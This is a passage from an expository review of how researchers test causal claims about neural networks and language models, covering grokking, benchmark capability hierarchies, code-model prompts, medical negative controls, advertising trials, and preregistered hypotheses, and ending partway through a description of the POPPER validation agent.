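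In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on the science of AI, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call prediction a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding. Someone could forecast a property of a model by fitting a curve to past training runs without knowing what causes that property. The paper calls for theories that also let researchers intervene during training and design training procedures that produce the results they want.

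### Fractal dimension with every hyperparameter fixed

Researchers can avoid the problem of fixing too few or too many hyperparameters by training several networks with the same hyperparameters but different random seeds. A seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so researchers still have different networks to compare.

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, did this for the fractal dimension of the path that a network's weights follow during training. This dimension describes, roughly, how densely the path fills the space around it. Earlier theoretical work had derived limits on the generalisation gap that rise with the dimension. Tan and colleagues tested a Euclidean version, based on ordinary distances between sets of weights, and a loss-based version, based on how differently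 two sets of weights perform on the training examples.

The experiment used six learning rates and six batch sizes, with ten seeds for each combination on two of the data sets. Across the whole grid, the Euclidean dimension of a seven-layer network for recognising handwritten digits had a correlation of 0.78 with the generalisation gap. The ratio of learning rate to batch size had a correlation of −0.98 with the gap, so confounding was an obvious possibility.

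For each batch size, the researchers calculated the conditional mutual information between dimension and gap given the learning rate. They then repeatedly shuffled values among networks with the same learning rate, redoing the calculation each time. This gave them a p-value, which the original test lacked.

| Data | Tests | Conditional independence rejected at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| House prices in California | 24 | 20 |
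| Handwritten digits | 24 | 4 |

The 24 tests for each data set cover two networks, two versions of the dimension and six batch sizes. About one of the 24 tests would result in a rejection by chance.

Tan and colleagues concluded that the relationship is not directly causal in the settings where the test did not reject independence. But each test used only about 60 networks, so it may have lacked power. For the seven-layer digit network with a batch size of 32, the mutual information test gave a p-value of 0.15, even though the partial correlation between Euclidean dimension and gap, given the learning rate, was 0.81. Either the partial correlation had not fully removed the influence of the learning rate, or the mutual information test failed to detect a strong dependence.

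The rejections on house prices do not support the theory either. For the seven-layer network with a batch size of 200, the partial correlation between loss-based dimension and gap was −0.82, so at a given learning rate, networks with higher dimensions tended to have smaller gaps, contrary to the theory's prediction. Over the whole grid, the correlation was 0.67. Even with the hyperparameters fixed, the seeds could be confounders, because the initial weights could affect both the path and the gap.

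The study also included two interventions. In the first, the researchers trained networks to memorise random labels, then started normal training from the resulting weights. This widened the gap, so the fractal dimension should have risen. It rose for AlexNet, an image classifier, but fell for another image classifier and for a five-layer digit network. In the second, they varied only the width of a network, and neither version of the dimension followed the gap. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that would explain when the measure works. Like the sign errors, these failures refute the claim that fractal dimension fully explains the gap, but the dimension could still be one of several causes.

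### Hyperparameters as treatments

Causal inference is much easier when the supposed cause is itself a hyperparameter. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, used 30,000 small image classifiers whose creators had drawn the hyperparameters independently at random. Comparing networks trained with different optimisers therefore shows the effect of the optimiser on anything the networks later produce.

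Karimi and colleagues studied how changing a hyperparameter affects a network's prediction for an image and the saliency map, which is supposed to show which pixels mattered for that prediction. They used a kernel to measure the size of each effect because neither output is a single number. If the maps explain the predictions, changes that greatly alter a prediction should also greatly alter its map. For comparison, the researchers used an artificial "explanation" that repeats the prediction, so the two effects correlate perfectly. The correlation was much lower for all four methods of making saliency maps.

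The researchers also estimated how much of a hyperparameter's effect on the map passes through the prediction. They shuffled the predictions between networks, recomputed the maps, and measured how much the correlation fell. By this estimate, the maps were furthest from the ideal in the most accurate networks. For two of the methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the hyperparameters' effect on the map did not pass through the prediction.

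The random draws protect this second analysis less well than the first. The researchers grouped the networks by accuracy, which is a collider because several hyperparameters affect it. Comparing optimisers within one accuracy group may therefore mix the optimiser's effect with the effects of other settings. Karimi and colleagues describe their separation of direct and indirect effects as an approximation.

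### Changing a representation while holding the weight norm fixed

An internal property of a network is harder to randomise than a hyperparameter because researchers can't set it before training starts. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to manipulate an internal property during training. They studied grokking, in which a network quickly memorises its training data but generalises only thousands of steps later.

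Weight norm is still a leading explanation for the delay, and other 2026 work by some of the same researchers derives limits on its length from a ratio of norms. But in 2025 Mallinar and colleagues produced grokking with a method that uses no neural network, so a network's weight norm cannot be necessary for grokking in general. Truong and colleagues propose that what matters in neural networks is how the representation, the set of numbers in the last layer before the output, varies across examples. They measure this by

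H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d,

where d is the number of directions in the representation and each p is the share of the total variation along one of them. H is 1 if the variation is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it lies along a single one.

The main experiments used a one-layer transformer, a small network of the same type as today's language models, that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. In all ten ordinary runs, H fell before test accuracy rose, on average 1,020 steps earlier, and the networks generalised when H was around 0.61. H's distance from this threshold explained about half of the variation in the time left until generalisation, while weight norm explained 7 per cent. H therefore predicts generalisation well, but these results don't show that it causes generalisation.

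The researchers then intervened to stop the variation from concentrating in a few directions. At every training step, they replaced each example's representation with a mixture of 90 per cent its own and 10 per cent another example's. In another group of runs, they also rescaled the weights so that their norm changed over training as it did in the ordinary runs.

| Condition | Runs that generalised | Average steps needed | Delay | p-value |
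|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 | | |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 | 5,060 | 0.044 |
| Mixing, with weight norm held to its ordinary course | 28 of 30 | 22,664 | 8,304 | 0.00005 |

(The paper's text gives the first delay as 5,020 steps, but the averages differ by 5,060.) The networks took even longer to generalise with the weight norm restored to its ordinary course. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that weight norm alone determines when a network generalises, because the timing should then have returned to normal. The average leaves out the two runs that had not generalised after 50,000 steps, so it probably understates the delay.

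The case for H as the cause is weaker. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may have changed the gradients, the optimiser's running estimates or the behaviour of the attention layer, any of which might have caused the delay. They think a fully causal claim would require randomised changes to H with explicit control of everything else that varies during training, and they know of nobody who has achieved this for any proposed mechanism of grokking. They therefore changed "causal" to "interventional" in the title and most of the text, although they still call the fall in H the "primary causal driver" in one proposition.

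Mixing may also have made the task harder, since each representation contained part of another example while its label stayed the same. The experiment had no group with rescaled weights but no mixing, so the extra 3,244 steps in the last row could come from the rescaling.

A fall in H is not sufficient for generalisation. When the researchers trained a simpler kind of network on a smaller version of the task, H dropped to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They still consider the fall necessary in their setting, but the paper seems to contradict itself on this point. According to a figure caption, mixing kept H from falling below the threshold, yet all ten mixed networks generalised. However, the paper attributes the two failed runs to H never crossing the threshold, which suggests that H did cross it in the successful runs and that mixing only slowed its fall. The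 value of H when each mixed network generalised would show which account is right.

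## Testing causal claims about language models

Researchers can test explanations of generalisation by training thousands of small networks, but few can train that many language models. Most instead look for causes in the scores of models that other people have trained, or in how one model responds to different inputs.

### A chain of capabilities

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a causal explanation, in which general ability helps a model follow instructions, and following instructions helps it solve mathematical problems. If this is right, developers could improve a model's mathematics by training it to follow instructions.

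The data are the scores of over 1,500 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Most of the models were made by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing base model such as Meta's Llama-3-8B. The base model is a confounder, since a better one tends to raise every score, so Jin and colleagues analysed the models built on each base separately. This holds the pretraining data and the number of parameters constant, but not the skill of the people who did the fine-tuning. A good team might collect better data for both instruction following and mathematics, and the two abilities would then correlate even if neither affected the other.

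The causal model has three unobserved capabilities:

z₁ = s₁

z₂ = a·z₁ + s₂

z₃ = b·z₁ + c·z₂ + s₃

The sources s₁, s₂ and s₃ stand for everything else that affects each capability, and they must be independent. Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the capabilities, and the weights in that sum must be the same for all base models. The weights a, b and c can differ between base models.

The differences between base models make it possible to find the order of the capabilities. Suppose there are only two, general ability g and mathematics m, and that g affects m. A technique called independent component analysis searches for combinations of the scores that are statistically independent of each other. With enough data it would find these:

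| | One combination | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A, where m = g + source | g | m − g |
| Base model B, where m = 2g + source | g | m − 2g |

Both base models share the combination g, so general ability comes first. If mathematics affected general ability, the base models would share m instead. If they shared no combination, neither order would fit and the analyst could reject the chain. With base model A alone she could never reject it, because nobody observes the capabilities directly and she could call either combination the first one. The method also can't find the order if g has the same effect on m in both base models, since they would then share both combinations.

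Jin and colleagues fitted three factors to models built on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The first factor closely follows scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The second follows scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and the third is almost identical to the score on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. A one-point rise in the second factor raises the third by about 0.3 points in the Llama models and by 0.5 to 0.6 in the Qwen models.

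### How small is a misfit of 0.04?

No real data set would fit these equations exactly, so Jin and colleagues measure how far the fitted sources are from being independent. Each fitted source should consist of a single independent component. The misfit is the share of a source's variance that comes from the other components, averaged over the three sources. They report a misfit of 0.04 for the worst-fitting base model.

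Even a misfit this small can hide a sizeable correlation, because the measure squares the weights. For Llama-3-8B the misfit is 0.033, yet the published covariances imply a correlation of about 0.39 between the sources of instruction following and mathematics. Teams that are good at both kinds of fine-tuning would produce a correlation like this. With more than 150 models in the group, 0.39 would be about five standard errors from zero if the sources were known exactly. The sources are estimated, so the true uncertainty is larger, and Jin and colleagues don't calculate a p-value. To get one, they could simulate scores from the fitted chain many times, repeat the whole analysis on each simulated set, and count how often the misfit reaches 0.04.

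The same simulation could be run on scores with no causal chain behind them. This matters because the search had many possible fits to choose from. The correct match between combinations and capabilities isn't known in advance, so for four base models the algorithm tries all 6⁴ = 1,296 matchings and keeps the best. The choice of base models also depended on the data. Jin and colleagues started with eight common ones, kept five whose scores varied in similar directions, and then dropped Qwen2-7B because the fit was better without it.

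A side analysis by Jin and colleagues suggests that a low misfit is weak evidence for a causal order. They applied the method to three mathematics subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and got a misfit of only 0.02. But the first factor in the order was close to college mathematics, with elementary and high-school mathematics after it, which they call counterintuitive. If that order is wrong, the main result's misfit of 0.04 can't be strong evidence that its order is right.

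The main result is also somewhat sensitive to which models are included. When the researchers added two smaller base models, the first factor changed from general ability to a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills, although the other two factors stayed much the same. When they removed fine-tuned models that scored worse on average than their own base model, the misfit rose from 0.04 to 0.13. The second check is hard to interpret because the average score is a collider. All the capabilities affect it, so selecting models by their average can itself create correlations between the sources.

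None of this tests an individual arrow, which is the biggest gap. The algorithm allows an arrow between every pair of capabilities, and Jin and colleagues skip the step that would check whether each arrow is needed. They acknowledge that two of the capabilities might be correlated without either affecting the other.

### Training models to follow instructions

In their one intervention, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and measured the effect on all six benchmarks. The fitted weights predict how much the MATH score will rise, so we can compare the prediction with the result.

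| Base model | IFEval, per cent | MATH, per cent | Rise in MATH | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 5 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | −1 | Not in the fitted model |

The predictions are rough. The second factor is about 0.93 × IFEval + 0.77 × MATH, minus smaller multiples of the other benchmarks, which the table leaves out. Llama-3-8B's IFEval score rose by 38 points, which raises the factor by about 0.93 × 38 = 35 points. With the fitted effect of 0.27, MATH should have risen by about 10 points, but it did not rise at all. The Qwen models improved by less than half the predicted amount.

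Jin and colleagues nevertheless count the experiment as support for the arrow from instruction following to mathematics. They also cite other developers' instruction-tuned models, which improved more. Those built on Qwen2.5-14B, for example, averaged 55 per cent on MATH, compared with 29 per cent for the base model. They excluded models specialised in mathematics, but the developers of the remaining models could still have trained them on some mathematics, so this comparison has the same confounder as the leaderboard.

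The failed predictions do not by themselves refute the arrow. Fine-tuning might have directly harmed the models' mathematical ability while improving it through instruction following. Training on the benchmark's own prompts might also have raised IFEval scores without much improving the models' general ability to follow instructions. But a developer who relied on the fitted weights would have expected better mathematics results than any of the three models achieved.

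The formula for the second factor is itself a problem, because a model that gains 10 points on MATH gains 7.7 points of "instruction following" even if it follows instructions no better than before. The formula also has a strange implication: if a developer improved only the third capability and MATH rose by 10 points, IFEval would have to fall by roughly 8 points to keep the second factor constant. Jin and colleagues say that improving mathematics in isolation is difficult, and they did not try this experiment, but it would be a much harder test of the chain than the one they ran.

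### Capabilities without a causal order

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fits a similar model to Open LLM Leaderboard data but does not claim that one capability causes another. In this "structured capabilities model", a language model's size affects its capabilities, which affect its scores, with some measurement error.

The causal model has to include language model size because size dominates comparisons across a whole leaderboard. Kearns finds that ordinary factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human abilities, produces one large factor that seems to be little more than a proxy for size. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models with the same base. But they interpret their first factor partly through its relation to pretraining compute, which varies only between base models, so that relation can't explain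 why one fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B reasons better than another.

Kearns includes measurement error explicitly, so a benchmark can be a noisy test of a capability. The other study's equations for the chain of capabilities have no term for measurement error, and the three factors fit two of the six benchmarks noticeably worse than the other four.

Kearns finds that the structured capabilities model fits better than factor analysis on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and that it predicts scores on held-out benchmarks better than scaling-law models that ignore measurement error. These comparisons are useful tests of whether the capabilities are real patterns rather than quirks of particular benchmarks. They don't test what would happen if somebody improved one capability, but Kearns's argument doesn't require that.

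### Bugs, layers and code models

Software engineering researchers were early users of refuters on language models. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) introduced do_code, a framework for explaining why models that write code succeed or fail. An analyst draws a causal graph, works out which variables to adjust for, estimates the effect, and then tries to refute the estimate. The refuters include a placebo treatment, a random common cause and a simulated unobserved common cause.

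Palacio and colleagues applied the framework to ten models in seven scenarios. One hypothesis was that bugs in the input make a model worse at predicting the code that follows. The presence of bugs did correlate with performance, but buggy and fixed code can also differ in length, which affects how hard the code is to predict. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found no apparent causal effect of the bugs. Adding or removing near-copies of code (which differ only in details such as names and comments) in the training data did seem to affect performance.

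They also found that the number of layers in a model correlated strongly with its performance but had an estimated effect close to zero, and concluded that confounding was present. These two numbers alone don't show confounding, because a correlation has no units and an effect is measured in units of the outcome. If each extra layer reliably raised the probability of the right prediction by 0.001, the correlation could be almost perfect and the effect close to zero without any confounder. To show confounding, one has to compare the effect before and after adjustment, on the same scale.

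### Do longer prompts produce better code?

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues extended do_code into a framework called CausalSE and used it to study prompts and generated code. They concluded that confounders explained the apparent benefit of longer prompts, but the detailed results suggest the opposite.

The sample was about 2,900 pieces of code from GitHub for GPT-3 to complete. The control prompt contained part of the code. A second prompt contained only the function's signature (the line with its name and inputs). The longest prompt contained the signature, part of the code, a description of what the function should do, and an instruction to return only code. The outcome was the normalised edit distance between the generated code and the original, so lower is better.

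| Method | Signature only, compared with control | Longest prompt, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.0090 | −0.0083 |
| Matching | 0.0042 (p = 0.42) | −0.0098 (p = 0.29) |
| Stratification | 0.0090 (p = 0.001) | −0.0083 (p = 0.001) |
| Weighting | 0.0090 (p = 0.001) | −0.0083 (p = 0.001) |

All three adjusted estimates use propensity scores, the estimated probabilities of receiving each prompt. Matching pairs cases with similar scores, and stratification compares cases within bands of similar scores. Only matching gave a non-significant result. For the longest prompt, matching produced a slightly larger improvement than the unadjusted comparison, but the estimate was less precise.

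Stratification and weighting gave the same answers as no adjustment, as expected from the study's design. The study has about 8,770 cases, three times the number of pieces of code, so each piece apparently went through all three prompts. If so, complex code was exactly as common with the short prompts as with the long one, and it could not have confounded the comparison. In effect, the researchers ran a controlled experiment and analysed it as if it were observational. The unadjusted difference of −0.0083 is a reduction of about 17 per cent in the average distance and is almost seven standard errors from zero.

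The refuters also count against the matching result. Adding a column of random numbers as a common cause should hardly change an estimate, but it more than doubled the matching estimate for the signature-only prompt, from 0.0042 to 0.0090, which is the unadjusted difference. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues noticed the change and described stratification and weighting as more robust, but those are the two methods that found a significant effect.

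Another analysis used the number of words in the prompt and the size of its vocabulary as instrumental variables. It gave an effect of 0.14 for both prompts, which is almost three times the average distance under the control prompt and in the wrong direction for the longest prompt. These variables are poor instruments because the words in a prompt are part of the treatment. For the longest prompt, the analysis failed both refuters. The placebo effect was 0.035 instead of zero, and adding a random common cause cut the estimate from 0.14 to 0.036.

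Adding a random common cause can't show whether a model lacks hidden variables, although Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues took these results as a sign that theirs did. The added variable is unrelated to everything, including any variable the researchers failed to measure. An estimate that changes when they add it is unstable, more likely because of the instruments or the software than because of hidden variables. Hidden variables could still bias an estimate that doesn't change.

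The experiment doesn't show why the longest prompt did better. That prompt described the function and also asked for only code. Its answers averaged 60 words, compared with 85 under the control prompt, so part of the shorter edit distance might come from leaving out comments and explanations rather than from better code. Adding the description and the "only code" instruction one at a time could separate their effects.

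### Setting how often a task appears in the training data

To estimate how many examples of a task a language model needs to see before it learns the task, researchers could compare tasks that are common in the training data with rare ones. But common tasks may also be easier, or may resemble other tasks in the data. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) measured how far such a comparison can mislead by building a small artificial setting where they could run both the comparison and an experiment.

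Probabilistic finite automata generated the training text. Such an automaton moves randomly between states and writes a symbol with each move. A "task" is, for example, predicting the next symbol in a particular state. The automaton is a confounder because it determines both how often a state occurs in the text and how difficult the text is to learn.

A made-up example shows what this can do. Suppose half the automata are simple and visit the target state 100 times in a typical corpus, while the other half are complex and visit it 400 times. A network's error depends on both the automaton and the number of visits:

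| | 100 visits | 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple automaton | 2 | 1 |
| Complex automaton | 6 | 4 |

More visits reduce the error for both simple and complex automata. But in ordinary samples, the corpora with 100 visits nearly all come from simple automata and have an error of 2, while those with 400 visits come from complex ones and have an error of 4, so more visits seem to increase the error. If a researcher instead sets the number of visits for every automaton, raising it from 100 to 400 lowers the average error from 4 to 2.5.

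Setting the number of visits without distorting the rest of the text is difficult. Generating corpora until one has the right number would take far too long if that number is unusual, so Snæbjarnarson and colleagues calculate how likely a random string is to contain the target 0, 1, 2 or more times. They use these probabilities to divide the required total among the strings, then generate each string one symbol at a time, favouring moves that still let the string reach its share.

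The main comparison used 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols for the correlational analysis, and interventions on 97 of them. The networks trained on the text were transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads text one symbol at a time). The error was the difference between the network's predicted probabilities and the automaton's true ones, counted only where the target occurred.

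When the target was a symbol and the researchers set how often it appeared, the error fell as occurrences increased. In the correlational analysis, the error rose until around 250 occurrences, then fell. Below that point, the two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether extra examples help or hurt. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues attribute this to the kind of confounding in the example: automata that rarely produce a symbol tend to be easier to learn.

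The correlational and interventional curves also differed in an experiment where all the automata had the same structure. The researchers varied only the probabilities of the automaton's moves, using 200 versions for the correlational analysis and 80 for the intervention. Part of this automaton produced strings with an odd number of b's, a pattern that is hard for transformers in theory. With more of these strings in the training data, the LSTMs' error on the pattern fell to about a tenth of the transformers'.

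Adjusting for the automaton would not have been a good substitute for the intervention, because the adjustment formula needs samples with few occurrences and samples with many from each automaton. The number of occurrences in an ordinary sample stays fairly close to what is usual for its automaton.

The intervention is also ambiguous, because there are many ways to increase the number of occurrences. Each corpus had a fixed number of strings, so the sampler could add visits to a state only by choosing longer strings or replacing strings of another type. The measured effect therefore includes the effects of those changes, and adding examples to an existing corpus might give a different result. The experiments show that confounding can be large enough to reverse a conclusion, but they do not show how large it is in natural language, where nobody can list the tasks or set how often each one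 occurs.

### Generating data from equivalent graphs

Researchers who can't intervene on the real system can still check whether their conclusion depends on which of several equivalent causal graphs is correct. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*. They used it on ordinary classifiers rather than language models, but the design would suit any claim that rests on a graph learned from data.

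The hypothesis in the researchers' leading example is that removing features from the training data makes a classifier less fair. The classifier uses American census records to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year, and the measure of unfairness is the gap between men and women in how often it recognises high earners. A discovery algorithm learned a causal graph but could not determine the direction of two arrows, which left up to four equivalent graphs. In one, gender affects occupation. In another, occupation affects gender, which the researchers interpret as occupation shaping how society perceives gender.

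Monjezi and colleagues fitted equations to both graphs, generated new data from each, and trained classifiers with different features left out. On data from the first graph, removing features mostly increased the gap, by up to 0.15, as earlier studies had found. On data from the second, removing features reduced the gap every time, by up to 0.13. They concluded that the practice is not robust.

The result is surprising because the direction of an arrow should not matter here. The outcome of training a classifier without one column depends only on the distribution of the data, because leaving out the column does not intervene on gender or occupation. Two equivalent graphs can both reproduce the original distribution, and if they had, the classifiers trained on their data would have behaved the same way apart from chance. At least one of the generated data sets must therefore differ from the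 census records in some way that matters for fairness, probably because the fitted equations were linear and gender has only two values in the data. The researchers discarded generated cases that were far from any real ones, but that check would not catch a wrong relationship between plausible values.

The experiment therefore tests the equations more than the graphs. A useful next step would be to train the same classifiers on the original records, remove the same features, and see which generated data set reproduces the changes in the gap. If neither does, the analyst should reject both sets of equations before drawing any conclusion about the arrows.

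## How many causal hypotheses are rejected in practice

A false hypothesis can survive a weak test, and a true one can fail because the test made a mistake. A count of rejections is therefore hard to interpret without the false rejection rate and the power. Suppose researchers test 100 causal hypotheses, of which 60 are false, and the false rejection rate is 5 per cent. The expected results depend on the power:

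| Power | False hypotheses rejected | True hypotheses rejected | Total rejected | False hypotheses among the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 | 5 | 57 of 95 (60%) |
| 50% | 30 | 2 | 32 | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| 90% | 54 | 2 | 56 | 6 of 44 (14%) |

A test with 5 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level rejects false hypotheses no more often than true ones, so passing it is not evidence that a hypothesis is true. Passing a refuter that uses only the recorded data is likewise not evidence that there is no hidden confounder.

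Anyone who knows the error rates can work backwards from the rejections:

share of hypotheses that are false = (rejection rate − false rejection rate) / (power − false rejection rate).

If a test with a 5 per cent false rejection rate rejects 32 per cent of hypotheses, then 60 per cent of the hypotheses are false if the test's power is 50 per cent, but only 30 per cent are false if its power is 95 per cent. If the real false rejection rate is 32 per cent, all of the hypotheses could be true. The permutation test rejected none of the three graphs that specialists had agreed on, while each of the 24 measures of generalisation failed in its worst environment. This difference reflects how strict the two tests are at least as much as how good the hypotheses are.

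The ideal way to estimate the rejection rate for published work would be to draw a random sample of published causal graphs, obtain the data and run the tests that each graph implies. The rates below come from narrower settings, in which researchers knew the right answer, had a trial to compare with, or wrote down their predictions in advance. *Refuted Causal Claims from Observational Studies* reviews claims that randomised trials and other stronger evidence later overturned, but a list like this can't give a rejection rate because it leaves out the claims that held up.

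### Medical questions with known answers

Medical researchers use negative controls to measure how often a standard analysis finds an effect where there is none. In *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018) compared 17 treatments for depression on 22 outcomes, such as stroke and nausea, using four American insurance databases. For each pair of treatments, they adjusted for patient characteristics selected using the data, often from tens of thousands on record. They also ran the same analysis on 52 negative controls, which were outcomes that none of the treatments should cause, such as ingrown nails.

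A later study, *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, measured its error rate with 22 negative controls, which were outcomes that stress should not affect. At the significance level of 0.625 per cent, about 0.14 false positives would be expected among 22 tests, but the study rejected the null hypothesis of no effect in 10 of them.

The biases behind these errors were small. For outcomes with no real effect, the expected range for 95 per cent of hazard ratios was 0.88 to 1.18. (A hazard ratio of 1.18 means that the outcome's rate is 18 per cent higher in one group.) But the database was so large that the standard errors were even smaller than the biases, and ordinary significance tests account only for chance, not for bias.

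Empirical calibration widens the allowance. It estimates the average m and the standard deviation v of the errors from the negative controls, on a logarithmic scale, and computes

z = (ln(hazard ratio) − m) / √(s² + v²),

where s is the ordinary standard error. The stress study's figures imply that m is about 0.023 and v about 0.075. Suppose an outcome has a hazard ratio of 1.15 with a standard error of 0.03. The ordinary z is 0.140/0.03 = 4.7, with a p-value of about 0.000003. The calibrated z is 0.117/0.081 = 1.5, with a p-value of about 0.15.

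After calibration, none of the 22 controls was significant, but this is a lenient check because the researchers had used the same 22 to fit the correction. None of the eight skin diseases was significant either. Calibration also reduces power, and adding patients cannot restore it because v does not shrink as the database grows. With these figures, an estimated increase in risk of less than about 25 per cent could never reach the study's significance level.

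The size of the problem varies between studies. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a study of a class of antibiotics, used exposures that should not affect the aorta as negative controls. On average, these exposures appeared to raise the rate of aortic damage by 18, 21 and 31 per cent in three databases. Calibration can correct for such errors only if the controls have the same kinds of bias as the effect of interest.

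### Advertising estimates set against trials

Researchers can use randomised trials to check observational estimates of nonzero effects. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. Each experiment randomly assigned users to a test group, which could see the campaign's ads, or a control group, which could not. Many experiments tracked several outcomes, for a total of 1,673 trials.

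For the observational estimates, the researchers ignored the control group and compared users in the test group who had seen an ad with those who had not. Facebook's delivery system takes into account how likely a user is to respond, so the people who saw an ad might have bought more anyway. The researchers adjusted for over 5,000 characteristics using propensity score stratification and double machine learning, which combines propensity scores with a model of the outcome. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which advertising increased each action among people who saw the ad.

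| Outcome | Trial | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The researchers tested the null hypothesis that the observational method and the trial give the same lift. At the 5 per cent level, they rejected it in 75 per cent of the 1,673 trials for double machine learning and in 89 per cent for propensity scores. The remaining estimates could still be inaccurate, because a very noisy estimate is hard to distinguish from the right answer.

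Adjusting with double machine learning gave estimates closer to the trial results than an unadjusted comparison did in about four-fifths of cases. Gordon and colleagues think the main problem was the data, because advertising platforms typically do not keep the details of each auction that determine who sees an ad. A placebo test would not have revealed the bias.

Medicine seems to have a better record. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) cites a comparison of trials with observational studies from 1985 to 1998, which found little evidence that the observational estimates were consistently larger or qualitatively different. This standard is much easier to meet than requiring the estimates to match in each case, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The depression study's results agreed with four of five clinical trial findings, but five are too few for a reliable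 rate.

### Predictions written down before the data

Some language model researchers now record their hypotheses before they see the results, so readers can count how many fail. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how 49 models respond to simulated users who want emotional support, using other language models to score the conversations. They wrote down ten hypotheses before scoring the relevant data and later reported that six were false, two were supported, one was partly supported and one had to wait for more data.

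The rejection rate is six out of ten hypotheses, or six out of the nine tested. One of the six was a joint claim that depended on two of the others, so it failed automatically when they did. Without it, the rate is five out of the eight tested.

Some predictions were demanding. One was that models' ability to hold back unwanted advice would improve sharply at a particular step up in size. The researchers measured the improvement as the probability that a random score from the larger model beats one from the smaller model, minus the probability of the reverse. They required at least 0.5, but the four model families they checked scored 0.05, 0.11, 0.21 and 0.40. A vaguer prediction, that larger models would do better, might have passed.

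Other rejections are less secure. One hypothesis was that the ability to match a user's emotional tone improves gradually with model size. The researchers rejected it because each of four families had a large jump between neighbouring models. But a smooth trend can also produce a large difference between two models of very different sizes, and the family they examined most closely had only three sizes. Another hypothesis was that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, do worse than ordinary models that use the same number of parameters. The raw data contradicted this, but the researchers then found that some of the ordinary models had been leaking their private reasoning into their replies. When those conversations were excluded, the ordinary model did better than the mixture-of-experts model in the largest pair, as predicted. Huang and colleagues now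 call this result exploratory, but they still count the hypothesis among the six.

Most of the ten were predictions about patterns rather than the effects of interventions. The study's clearest causal test was of the claim that step-by-step reasoning makes models worse at holding back advice. Three reasoning models had scored about two points lower on a ten-point scale than related chat models. Because the reasoning and chat models also differed in many other ways, the researchers switched reasoning on and off within each of 11 models. None became significantly worse with reasoning on. The average change was +0.17 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.17 to +0.57, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

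They also argue that a well-calibrated procedure should reject six in ten hypotheses. The rejection rate alone cannot establish that the procedure is well calibrated, because stricter thresholds or worse hypotheses would also raise it. The complete list of outcomes is valuable because readers can see which hypotheses failed and judge each rejection for themselves.

Smaller studies have also reported failed predictions. *Not One Belief* (2026), on how language models express confidence, registered two hypotheses, and both failed. One was that models would state more confidence after a user tried to mislead them, but they stated less. *Before the Choice* (2026) registered a prediction that a probe, a tool for reading a model's internal activations, could detect an "unchosen state". On 293 pairs of test cases, the probe did about as well as chance. The researchers could not tell whether the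 information was missing or the probe had failed to read it.

### An agent that tests the null hypothesis

Language models can generate hypotheses much faster than people can check them, so some researchers have automated the checking too. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER. Given a hypothesis such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use as a signal), it works as follows:

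1. A design agent reads descriptions of the available data tables, but not the data, and proposes an experiment with its own null hypothesis.
2. Another model judges whether the main null hypothesis, that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, implies the experiment's null hypothesis. If the link is too weak, the design agent must propose something else.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code for the experiment and reports a p-value.
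4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier experiments. If the product reaches a threshold, it declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise, it designs another experiment until it runs out of attempts.

Despite its name, POPPER tests for evidence against the null hypothesis of no relationship rather than against the hypothesis it is given, so a hypothesis that falls short of the threshold is left unproven but has not been rejected.

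An e-value is a number that cannot be negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One formula that meets this condition is

e = 0.5 / √p.

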